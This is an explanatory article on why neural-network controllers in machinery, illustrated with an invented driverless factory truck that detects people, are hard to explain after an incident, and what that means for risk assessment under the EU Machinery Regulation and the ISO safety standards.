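# Why neural-network controllers are hard to explain after an incident, and what that means for manufacturers assessing residual risk

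## Safety functions, residual risk and neural networks

A neural-network controller is software that has learned its task from examples and whose output steers a machine or stops it. Manufacturers use them in driverless trucks, robots and mobile machinery, often to find people in camera images, which hand-written rules do badly. When the network makes a mistake and someone gets hurt, its makers may have every number it computed and still not know why it produced that output. In the European Union this is also a legal problem, because a manufacturer must estimate the risk its machine poses, reduce it, and tell users about the risk that remains.

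On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a directive from 2006. It will also be the main law for AI that protects people around machines. The EU's AI Act would have applied its own requirements for "high-risk" systems to such AI, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from that regime. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reprints the article that requires this. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French briefing on the change, lists vision systems that detect humans among the devices affected.

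The example throughout is an invented machine of that kind, a driverless truck that carries pallets through a factory along aisles where people also walk. A neural network processes each image from a forward-facing camera, and when the network's output indicates a person ahead, the control system applies the brakes. The manufacturer trained the network before sale and then froze it, so its parameters no longer change. The manufacturer is also invented, and all figures for both are illustrative.

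### The manufacturer's five steps

Annex III, Part B of the Machinery Regulation sets out five steps that the manufacturer repeats until the risk is low enough. ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, has the same five steps.

The manufacturer first defines the limits of the machine, meaning its intended use and any misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. For the truck, these limits cover the aisles and their lighting, the people who walk there and what they wear, and predictable misuse such as workers riding on the pallet. Together they make up the truck's operating conditions, the range of places, people, light, weather and uses for which the assessment holds. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, adds limitations on the use of AI to the limits of a machine, and gives the type of training data as an example. If a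 truck's network learned only from images of brightly lit halls, the yard outside would then be beyond the truck's limits. The revision is not yet in force. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards institute's notice of the draft, gives 14 September 2026 as the deadline for public comment.

Next, the manufacturer identifies the hazards, which are potential sources of injury, and the situations in which someone could be exposed to them. A moving, loaded truck is a hazard, and the situation becomes hazardous when a person is standing in its aisle.

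The third step is to estimate the risk. The regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows how engineers usually split the probability into three parts: how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could still avoid the injury. The severity of an injury from the truck depends on the truck's mass and speed, and exposure depends on the layout of the factory. A person may be able to jump clear, or may have their back turned. The network mainly affects the likelihood of the dangerous event, which here is the truck failing to stop. An unexplained error by the network therefore makes the probability estimate less reliable but doesn't change the severity estimate.

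In its draft, ISO accepts that many applications permit only a qualitative estimate of risk, and advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk before refining the estimate. It also warns manufacturers not to presume that the risk is low because there have been few accidents, or none. That warning matters for a new kind of controller, which has hardly any accident history.

In the fourth step, the manufacturer evaluates the estimate and decides whether the risk needs reducing. In the fifth, it reduces the risk, following the regulation's order of preference. Design comes first, which for the truck could mean a lower top speed or aisles that people cannot enter. Protective measures, such as detecting people and stopping, come second and address the risks that design could not remove. Information for users comes last and covers the residual risks that the protective measures leave,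 any special training, and any protective equipment that people need to wear.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. ISO treats some residual risk as unavoidable in any product and asks that it be tolerable. The draft also distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user, here the factory, adds its own, such as marked walkways. The manufacturer has to work out the first before it can tell the factory anything useful about the second.

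### Safety functions and performance levels

Stopping for a person is a safety function. The European Union defines the term as a function that serves a protective measure, is meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and could increase that risk if it failed. The definition is based on what the function does for people, whatever technology performs it. A neural network that counts pallets in camera images has no safety function, but it becomes part of one if the brakes depend on its output.

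Lundteigen stresses that a safety function includes the whole chain from the input device, through the logic, to the part that acts. In the truck, these are the camera, the computer with its neural network, and the brakes. Engineers express the reliability of the whole chain as a dangerous failure rate, the average number of failures per hour that could lead to harm. ISO 13849, one of two standards for safety-related control systems, divides these rates into five performance levels, from PL a (least reliable) to PL e (most reliable).

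| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | at least 1 in 100,000, under 1 in 10,000 | over 10,000 hours, up to 100,000 |
| PL b | at least 3 in 1 million, under 1 in 100,000 | over 100,000 hours, up to about 333,000 |
| PL c | at least 1 in 1 million, under 3 in 1 million | over about 333,000 hours, up to 1 million |
| PL d | at least 1 in 10 million, under 1 in 1 million | over 1 million hours, up to 10 million |
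| PL e | at least 1 in 100 million, under 1 in 10 million | over 10 million hours, up to 100 million |

The other standard, IEC 62061, uses "safety integrity levels" (SIL) instead, and PL d corresponds to SIL 2.

The risk assessment determines which level a safety function must reach. Suppose it requires PL d for the truck's stop function, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If each truck works 4,000 hours a year, that limit equals one dangerous failure in 250 truck-years. This may seem remote to a factory with three trucks, but a manufacturer with 1,000 in service would expect four a year at that rate, though not all of them would injure anyone. The limit applies to the whole stop function, so the network's failure rate must be low enough to leave room for failures of the camera, the computer and the brakes.

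Annex III sets a stricter requirement, without failure rates, that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations". Taken literally, that would rule out a good deal of ordinary machinery. But the annex also allows for objectives that the state of the art may not be able to meet, in which case the machine must come as close to them as possible. In practice, the performance level defines numerically how close is close enough.

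Two kinds of fault can use up the allowance. A random hardware fault occurs when a part wears out or breaks, such as a spring in the truck's brake. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will fail, but records of many identical springs give a failure rate. A systematic fault is in the design, and it causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. ISO and IEC's technical report on AI in safety functions, TR 5469, defines a systematic failure as one that is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can eliminate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints the report unchanged. Replacing a broken spring with an identical one repairs a random fault, but an identical replacement for a wrongly designed brake would have the same systematic fault.

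### What the network computes

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. The camera image goes in as a list of numbers, which give the brightness and colour at each point. Small units, arranged in layers, process the list. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero:

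output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x* values are the inputs, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is the offset. Each layer feeds its results to the next, and the last layer produces a score, perhaps between 0 and 1, for "person ahead". The truck brakes when the score passes a threshold. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and a network that processes images commonly has millions of them.

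Training sets the parameters' values. Engineers start with arbitrary numbers and run through the network a large set of images that people have labelled "person" or "no person". A program measures how far the network's scores are from the labels, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After many thousands of rounds, the scores mostly match the labels. Engineers never choose a parameter's value to represent a leg or a helmet.

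TR 5469 attributes the difficulty to the network's parameters, which carry the knowledge about the task. Without them, a network resembles a software library or a compiler, and existing safety standards can largely deal with it. If an engineer writes the parameters by hand, as is feasible for a simple formula, a reviewer can check them against what the engineer knows. According to the report, the learned parameters of complex models such as neural networks are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse or verify.

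The truck's network is a controller in the sense used here because its output determines whether the truck stops or keeps going, even though it does not steer. A network that set the truck's speed directly would also be a controller.

Explainability and transparency are different properties. ISO and IEC define explainability as the ability of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. Transparency means that the relevant people can get appropriate information about the system's internal processes. The truck's manufacturer could be about as transparent as a company can be, giving an investigator the training images, the program and every parameter, and the investigator would still not know why the network missed a particular worker. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a useful level of explainability is often possible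 without much transparency. The text also warns that a clear and coherent account of a decision can still be inaccurate or incomplete.

### Why the cause matters

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (April 2021), the first version of the Machinery Regulation, questioned whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. Later that year, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), from Germany's occupational safety and standardization commission (KAN) and federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), wrote in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* that designers of complex systems such as neural networks had often been "unable to explain satisfactorily, even after the event," why those systems behaved as they did. Because training data represent only a subset of all possible inputs, a manufacturer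 also cannot reliably exclude that some input during the machine's life will produce a wrong decision. The paper sorts machine designs, including driverless trucks, by whether they can be assessed with proven methods.

Networks have become far more capable in the five years since, but the 2024 ISO/IEC report opens by describing the same problem, that it is difficult to explain why machine-learned functions behave as they do and to guarantee their performance.

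An ordinary software fault shows why a manufacturer needs an explanation for a failure even if it can fix the machine without one. Suppose an older version of the truck, with a laser scanner and conventional software in place of the network, fails to stop for a worker. An engineer can trace the decision back through the code because, according to the ISO/IEC report, a programmer's intentions generally go into software by a logical process. The engineer finds that the stop routine reacts only when the scanner's signal changes from "clear" to "occupied". A timer blocks that signal for 0.2 seconds after each switch from reverse to forward, so the routine misses anyone who steps in front of the truck during that time.

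From this finding, the manufacturer knows that the failure will recur on every truck with this software whenever someone steps into its path within 0.2 seconds of a switch to forward. It can also estimate how often. If a truck switches to forward 30 times an hour, the gap is open for 6 seconds an hour, or one six-hundredth of the time. If people step into its path twice an hour, at moments unrelated to the switching, the truck will fail to detect one of them about every 300 hours. That rate is more than 3,000 times the upper limit of PL d, so the manufacturer knows that the old risk estimate was badly wrong, and by how much.

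Knowing the cause also lets the engineer repair the fault and test the repair. The repair is to delete the timer and make the routine respond for as long as the signal reads "occupied". To test it, the engineer pushes a dummy into the gap, checks that the old software misses it and the new software stops, and confirms in the code that no other route leads to the same failure.

Suppose a truck that uses a neural network to detect people fails to stop for a worker in a yellow rain jacket, who is crouching beside a pallet with low sun coming through an open loading door. The manufacturer can run the recorded image through the frozen network again and get the same wrong score, but this doesn't show what caused the error. It might be the crouch, the jacket, the glare, a combination of them, or some pattern in the pixels that nobody has a name for. People crouch beside pallets all day, but the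 sun is at that angle on only a few mornings a year, so the estimated failure rate can change by a factor of hundreds depending on which cause the manufacturer assumes. It is just as hard to know whether a repair has worked. After training on more pictures of crouching workers, the network may handle the original image correctly, but that proves little if the glare caused the failure.

A reasonable objection is that manufacturers could treat a neural network as they treat a spring. They have never known why a particular spring broke when it did, and the standards let them work with a failure rate. Mattiuzzo and colleagues give this idea some support. Safety engineers had until then assumed random faults only in hardware and attributed every software failure to systematic faults. The group considered that division no longer tenable for most machine-learning methods. Its main example was a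 system that goes on learning in service, though it also saw problems in assessing fixed systems.

For a frozen network, the old division between random and systematic failures still seems to hold, at least in principle. The same input gives the same output, and only a change to the network removes the error, which is what ISO and IEC mean by a systematic failure. But the label has lost its practical benefit, because the manufacturer cannot name the conditions that trigger the failure. The ISO/IEC report observes that such models are often deterministic, but their output seems probabilistic because their surroundings are so varied. A failure rate therefore describes the network and its surroundings together, and a rate measured in one factory may not hold in another, for example if the loading doors face a different direction. Unlike springs, which fail more or less independently, the trucks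 all carry the same network and share its weakness.

A manufacturer's duty continues after the sale. According to Mattiuzzo and colleagues, the law says that a machine must not, at any time in its expected life, present a greater risk than its maker accepted in the assessment before sale. An incident calls that assessment into question, and if the cause is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the case of the crouching worker was one of the rare failures that PL d allows or the first sign of a failure rate far above that level.

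Trade unions have also raised this concern. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece from the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record exists to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The scenario is hypothetical and is not evidence of how often such incidents happen. It also combines two problems that need different remedies, missing records and a network that is hard to explain. A good record would show whether the camera delivered a usable image, and so could establish whether the sensor was at fault. If the image was usable, investigators would be left with the network and the numbers it computed.

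## Why a full record of the computation does not give a cause

A computer can easily log every input, product and sum behind the truck's score for one image. Engineers can usually use such a record to find the fault when ordinary software fails. But a neural network can fail even when every recorded step is correct, so an engineer with a complete record may still be unable to identify a fault.

### A fault in ordinary code

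In September 1999, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low into the Martian atmosphere, and its operators never heard from it again. NASA's investigation board traced the loss to a program on the ground that reported the effect of small thruster firings. The program gave its output in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds required by a written specification, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of the thrusters by a factor of 4.45.

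Engineers found the mismatch six days after the loss. When they recalculated the path with corrected values, the spacecraft's closest approach to Mars came out at 57 kilometres, below both the planned 226 and the minimum of 80 that it could survive. The mismatch was harder to find than six days suggests, since the navigation team had noticed odd figures in April and never resolved them. But once the board had its answer, there was little dispute, because it could point to a sentence in the specification that the program had not followed, and that one error accounted for the loss.

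The truck's software also contains ordinary code, including the lines that multiply and add. If one of those lines were wrong, an engineer could find it in the same way. In the case of the crouching worker, suppose that they are all correct.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A made-up network with two inputs and two units already shows the difficulty. The input *x*₁ is the contrast between a shape and its background, and *x*₂ is the shape's height in the image, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The network computes:

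*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

score = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The truck stops if the score exceeds 0.5. A person appears with a contrast of 0.6 and a height of 0.5. The first unit gives 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1, the second gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the score is 0.2, so the truck keeps going. This is the full record of the computation, and it contains no mistake.

One engineer tests whether the person's height in the image mattered by calculating the slope, which is how much the score changes for a small change in height. Both units are above zero here, so the score is (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂), or 2*x*₁ − 1. The height cancels out, so the slope is zero. At this contrast, the score stays at 0.2 for any height from 0.4 to 0.6. The engineer concludes that height did not matter and that the contrast was too low, because at the same height any contrast above 0.75 would have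 stopped the truck.

A second engineer keeps the contrast at 0.6 and moves the person further.

| Height *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | stops |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | keeps going |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | keeps going |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | keeps going |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | stops |

This engineer concludes that the person's vertical position in the image was decisive, because the truck would have stopped for the same person at the same contrast near the top or bottom.

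Both have done the arithmetic correctly. They disagree because one compared the actual image with slightly different ones and the other with very different ones, and the record covers only the image that occurred. To choose between them, the manufacturer needs to know where people appear in the truck's images, which is a fact from outside the network. If everyone within stopping distance appears at a height between 0.4 and 0.6, the factory floor should be checked for low contrast. If workers also crouch and climb ladders, the explanation should include height too. Attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, require the same choice of comparison and are tested in a later section.

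The record does not identify a repair either. The truck would have stopped if the threshold had been 0.15, if the offset in the first unit had been −0.6 instead of −1, or if the network had multiplied *h*₂ by 5 before adding it. Each change would affect other images differently, and the arithmetic does not show which of them, if any, would correct a fault.

### No specification for the steps in between

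Everyone agrees that the truck should have stopped, but no document states what *h*₁ should have been. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the choice of training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) take the place of a formal specification. The requirements are implicit in the images, so there are no individual statements to trace a piece of behaviour back to.

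The manufacturer may be unable to write the missing specification in full. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete specification, with the correct output for each possible input, infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. Even for a requirement as plain as "detect a pedestrian in the road", someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the network must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.

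The truck's manufacturer can and should answer those questions. For example, it might require the network to detect anyone within 6 metres who is at least half visible. After the incident, an investigator could use that requirement to establish that the network failed. But the requirement applies to the network's output, so the investigator could not use it to judge any of the millions of numbers the network computed to produce that output.

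This undermines the traceability that safety engineers normally depend on. In *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, Markus Borg of the Swedish research institute RISE describes how engineers link each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. These links are central to a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Borg asks where the link should lead when a neural network implements the requirement. It could lead to the code that calls the network, the network's architecture, its weights or particular training images, and he suspects that assessors will want several of these. An engineer can make all of those links, but none leads to a line that a reviewer can read and compare with the requirement.

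The cause may also lie outside the record. Burton adapts a standard model of failure in which a weakness in the training data or the architecture leaves the network with an insufficiency, which a particular input then triggers. The wrong output becomes a failure if no later check catches it. A log of the incident begins when the image arrives, so it would not show that a training set assembled months earlier had too few pictures taken against low sun. The manufacturer could log every round of training as well, but would then have the same problem with a larger record.

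### Computation spread over many units

Neither unit in the small network represents height. The first, *h*₁, outputs a larger value for shapes higher in the image, and the second, *h*₂, outputs a larger value for lower ones. An engineer who studied only one unit would get the effect of height wrong. The flat stretch in the middle, where the truck fails to stop, appears only when the two outputs are added.

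In a real network, thousands of units interact like this. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They and their colleagues understood the code and could inspect every weight and step, yet felt they had no real grasp of how the network told a cat from a dog.

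Lillicrap and Kording argue that some skills cannot be compressed into a short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found such a list for the board game Go, where any small set of rules leaves out much that matters. They expect object recognition to be more like Go, because the visible world is full of arbitrary detail. Researchers had not managed to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions either.

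If that is right, any account of the truck's network short enough for an engineer to follow leaves something out, possibly the part that concerns the crouching worker. Lillicrap and Kording present this as a conjecture, though, and allow that someone may yet find a useful intermediate language for describing trained networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) gives slightly more reason for hope. It argues that some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity should exist, though it might not be satisfying. Research on individual neurons, covered later with the other methods of explanation, is one way to look for such a description.

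Complete access to a system does not guarantee that anyone will find an explanation of how it works, even where one exists. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) recounts an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers understand down to the individual transistor. They emulated the chip, had it run three video games, and applied a wide range of neuroscience's usual data-analysis methods. The results looked much like findings about brains, but none of them revealed how the processor works. So a failure to explain a network doesn't prove that it has no explanation. A manufacturer that plans to store everything and leave the analysis until after an accident also risks being unable to find that explanation.

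Because the computation is spread across the network's parameters, engineers also cannot check one safety measure at a time. According to TR 5469, engineers of conventional safety software assign measures to each identified risk, usually design them not to interfere with each other, and test them separately. Suppose the truck's manufacturer had foreseen the risk to crouching workers and added 5,000 images of them to the training set. Those images would have altered the same parameters as all the others. The network would have had no separate module for crouching workers that engineers could test, and the added images might have weakened its response to something else.

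### Small changes in the image

Networks can also respond strongly to input differences that nobody would think to mention in an explanation. TR 5469 describes how an optimisation procedure can find tiny changes to an input, generally invisible to people, that produce a very different output.

A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose an image consists of a million numbers between 0 and 1, and raising any one of them raises or lowers the score by a thousandth as much. If these rates stay constant, shifting every number by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1, which is enough to turn a confident detection into a miss. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Its typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would change the score by about 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.001.

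TR 5469 warns that hardware faults or noise already in the input can noticeably shift the output, even when nobody is choosing pixel values to fool the truck. Weather and light change many pixels together, so they fall somewhere between random noise and an attack. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), fog density and the sun's angle above the horizon had more effect on detecting and locating objects than any other weather parameter. In one test, detection confidence also fluctuated from one moment to the next.

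This kind of fluctuation makes it hard to state a cause. Suppose two consecutive images of the crouching worker look identical to a person, but the network's scores for them are 0.48 and 0.53, on either side of the threshold. He was crouching against low sun in both images, so that cannot explain why the network detected him in only one.

A laser scanner also has a threshold, and it may detect a person standing at the edge of its stopping zone one moment and miss them the next. But that threshold is a distance, so an engineer can measure how far away the person stood, compare that with the setting and change the setting. The network's boundary separates combinations of a million numbers, and usually nobody can describe what changes when an image crosses it.

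### Equally accurate networks that fail on different images

An experiment in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that the training images do not fully determine what the network gets wrong, so even a patient investigator may not find the full reason in them.

The group, most of them at Google, trained 50 networks of a common type, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. They used the same images and the same program and changed only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the "random" choices in training, such as the starting values of the weights. All 50 networks scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images. They then tested the networks on distorted copies of those images and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

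| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Brightness distorted | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Contrast distorted | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The networks' scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary images also did little to predict which networks would cope better with a given distortion. Average scores hide some of the disagreement, since pairs of these networks gave different answers on an average of 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of ObjectNet images. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test but differ elsewhere.

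They found the same thing in a medical system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two networks that differed only in their seed gave similarly reliable confidence scores for the four types of camera used in training, but the reliability of their scores clearly differed for a fifth type. A truck manufacturer that changes its camera supplier could have the same problem without changing any of the network's weights.

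Larger networks with more training data do better. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a bigger network pretrained on a much larger image collection. Its accuracy was 86.2%, and pairs of copies disagreed on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with 1,500 networks trained on medical images. The networks were trained in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, which used 1,000 of these networks, only two were statistically distinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of samples whose diagnosis depended on the choice of network ranged from 1.2% in one set of blood-cell images to 50% in one set of breast ultrasounds. With a network that had nearly four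 times as many parameters, disagreement fell on the image sets where accuracy rose and hardly changed on the others.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and compared those whose accuracy was within a set margin, at most three percentage points, of the best. These networks gave conflicting answers on up to about half of the test images when classifying small photographs into ten categories, and typically on less than 20% when classifying pictures of clothing. An image counts as conflicting if any two networks in the group disagree, so this measure gives higher figures than D'Amour's average over pairs. Apicella and colleagues also found signs that networks giving the same answer can rely on different parts of the input, but they caution that their method of comparing attributions cannot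 prove a difference in mechanism.

None of these experiments used a network that detects people from a truck, and networks with only two possible answers have fewer ways to disagree, so the percentages don't apply to that task. The effect has appeared with photographs, scans and other data, and it is common in industry. Companies that replace one model with another call the changed predictions "churn", and a large body of research tries to reduce it, according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026).

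This undermines the truck manufacturer's most natural explanation of the incident. Suppose the manufacturer says the network missed the worker because the training set had too few images of people crouching against the sun. It then trains a second network on the same images with a different random seed. The second network is just as accurate overall, but it stops the truck for the worker. The shortage of images may have made a miss more likely, but it cannot be the whole cause, because both networks were trained on the same images. The rest of the cause is the seed, an arbitrary starting number, and no one can inspect a factory for the conditions in which that number is dangerous.

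Comparing retrained networks can still be useful. Lockfisch and colleagues found some images that nearly every network in a group got wrong, which suggests a problem with the data or the task. The manufacturer would have good reason to examine its training set if 50 retrained networks all missed the crouching worker, but the training set would explain much less if only three did.

### Each action changes the next image

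The analysis so far covers a single image, but the truck processes a stream of them, and how it moves after each one affects what the camera records next. Suppose the truck travels at 2 metres per second and the camera takes ten images a second, so it moves 20 centimetres between images. The worker comes into view 6 metres ahead, and the truck needs 1.5 metres to stop. Detecting the worker in any of the first 23 images would prevent the collision, but the network misses the worker in all of them.

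An event is usually counted as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If one detection is enough to stop the truck, each of the 23 misses passes this test, since a detection in that image alone would have saved the worker. The test therefore cannot single out one miss as the cause. Burton's question about how many misses in a row are tolerable is relevant because the failure lies in the sequence as much as in any image in it.

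A correct action can also lead to the next error. In the small network, a person with a contrast of 0.6 at height 0.05, near the bottom of the image, gets a score of 0.55, and the truck brakes. Braking tips the truck forward and points the camera slightly downwards, so the person appears higher in the image, at 0.15, and the score drops to 0.45. If the control system releases the brakes whenever the score falls below the threshold, the truck levels out, the score rises, and the truck brakes again, so it moves towards the person in jerks. The log for the second image contains a low score and correct arithmetic, and an investigator who looked only at that image would not learn that braking had lowered the score. A worker who sees the truck slow down may also take that as permission to cross.

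Every controller, even a thermostat, is part of a loop like this. Engineers can analyse the loop when the controller follows a short formula, because they know how the controller will respond to each change it causes. For the truck, they would need to know how the score responds to every change in the image that braking or not braking can cause. To work out what would have happened if the network had detected the worker in the fifth image, an investigator needs a sixth image that the camera never took. The section on reconstructing incidents discusses how far a recording can make up for that.

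### Complex software and human drivers

Decision trees, like neural networks, can be hard to understand. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer. Engineers usually regard it as easy to explain, but TR 5469 notes that decision trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand. Mattiuzzo and colleagues make a similar point about very complex trees. They also describe a simpler tree that detects faulty sensors in a die-casting plant, which engineers can assess with proven methods.

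Disputes over the cause of an accident can also persist when the software is a large conventional program and investigators have access to its code. After reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of the cars' software. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that there was no electronic cause for unintended high-speed acceleration. In October 2013, a court in Oklahoma heard a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. According to Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs, Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, while the plaintiffs' experts blamed defects in the software and its safety architecture.

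So a manufacturer would gain little by replacing its network with an enormous decision tree or tangled old code. How easily a system can be explained depends more on its size and how it was built than on whether it is a neural network. Even so, experts on one side of the Toyota case could name a defect in the code, and those on the other could examine it and deny that it had caused the crash. Experts on the truck's network would have no such defect to name. Lillicrap and Kording observe that heavily simplified systems tend to perform poorly on complex tasks, so a truck that recognised people using a program short enough to read might hit more of them.

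Another objection is that factories let people drive forklifts even though they can't fully explain their mistakes either. Lillicrap and Kording give this some support by arguing that learning shapes the connections in a brain much as training shapes a network's weights, and that the brain may be just as hard to understand as a result. No forklift driver could meet a demand for a complete account of how a decision came about.

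The manufacturer only needs to know when the failure will happen again. A driver who says "the sun was in my eyes" may be mistaken, but the investigator can check that explanation against the time of day and the direction of the doors. The network's score of 0.2 doesn't identify a condition to check. All the trucks also share one network, so a fault in it could affect every truck, whereas a driver's bad habit is limited to that driver.

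However, an investigator can run experiments on a network that would be impossible with a driver. Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding a trained network must be far easier than understanding a brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment. With a frozen network and a recorded image, the manufacturer can at least try a thousand edited versions of the scene, for example with the sun in different places. It may find out when the network fails without ever being able to explain why.

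## Deciding what the network may do in a safety function

The harm an unexplained error can do depends on the job the manufacturer gives the network. The manufacturer has to choose that job before estimating any failure rate. The choice also affects whether an independent organisation must assess the network before the truck goes on sale.

### Whether anyone can assess the risk

Mattiuzzo and colleagues sort machine designs into four cases, numbered 0, 1, 2a and 2b. The cases depend on whether a control system's decisions can affect safety and, if they can, whether proven methods exist to assess them.

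In case 0, the decisions cannot affect safety. One example is a robot that uses machine learning to improve how it packs parts of varying size onto pallets. Fixed limits on the size and weight of the load apply whatever the robot has learned, so a bad packing decision creates no new hazard.

However, the risk assessment has to assume a demand rate, which is how often the limits will need to intervene, and the learned strategy must not exceed it. Suppose the weight limiter fails on one demand in 10,000. If the robot tries to overload a pallet once a week, the limiter will fail about once in 190 years. If the robot tries once a minute, the limiter will fail about once a week.

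Whether a system belongs in Case 0 also depends on who might be near the machine. Mattiuzzo and colleagues include a sprayer that recognises weeds in Case 0 because a filtered or pressurised cab protects the worker inside. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a similar sprayer as possibly safety-relevant because it could endanger people nearby.

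In case 1, the decisions affect safety, but engineers can assess all of them with proven methods. The die-casting plant with the decision tree is an example. Its sensors shut the plant down if the pressure or temperature leaves the safe range, and the tree triggers a safe stop if it detects a fault in the sensors or other hardware. The tree reduces the amount of duplicate safety equipment the plant needs. The group accepts this because people can interpret the tree and it doesn't keep learning in service, so engineers can check it with recognised software-quality methods.

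In case 2a, manufacturers cannot assess the learned part with proven methods, but the rest of the machine keeps the risk acceptable whatever that part outputs. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a driverless truck that operates in an area people can enter and uses machine learning to improve its navigation. Conventional sensors and conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions, so the manufacturer can still assess any risk from a strange choice of route.

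Another 2a example is a large machine tool whose guards and sensors already meet the legal requirements. A learned system adds a warning sound when someone enters the danger zone. It keeps learning in service but cannot influence the machine's controls. The group sees this as a way to gain experience for future applications. It leaves aside how the warning might change operators' behaviour, which could matter if people came to treat silence as a sign of safety.

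Case 2b differs from the 2a truck only in that machine learning now adjusts the speed. Nobody can interpret or explain the method, and it continues to learn while the truck is working. Mattiuzzo and colleagues conclude that this truck does not meet the legal requirements, because there is no proven way to assess its risk and the manufacturer therefore cannot reliably reduce that risk to an acceptable level. They do not say that the truck is dangerous, and they note that it need not create any new hazards.

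A 2b truck could therefore be safer than the law requires and still be unacceptable. Suppose its true rate is one dangerous failure in 5 million hours, well within PL d. Without an accepted way to show this, the manufacturer cannot prove it to an authority or a customer, and neither can tell the truck from a much worse one. Keeping a good machine out of factories is a drawback of the rule, but admitting machines of unknown risk would leave no way to exclude the bad ones.

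The verdict can change without any change to the truck. Mattiuzzo and colleagues name four conditions that would make the 2b truck acceptable:

- Its developers can follow a recognised method, for example from a harmonised standard (a European standard that gives manufacturers who follow it a presumption of meeting the law).
- Someone can check the reliability of the learned part.
- The safety function reaches its required performance level with that part included.
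- A check after each round of learning confirms that the truck still respects the limits in the risk assessment.

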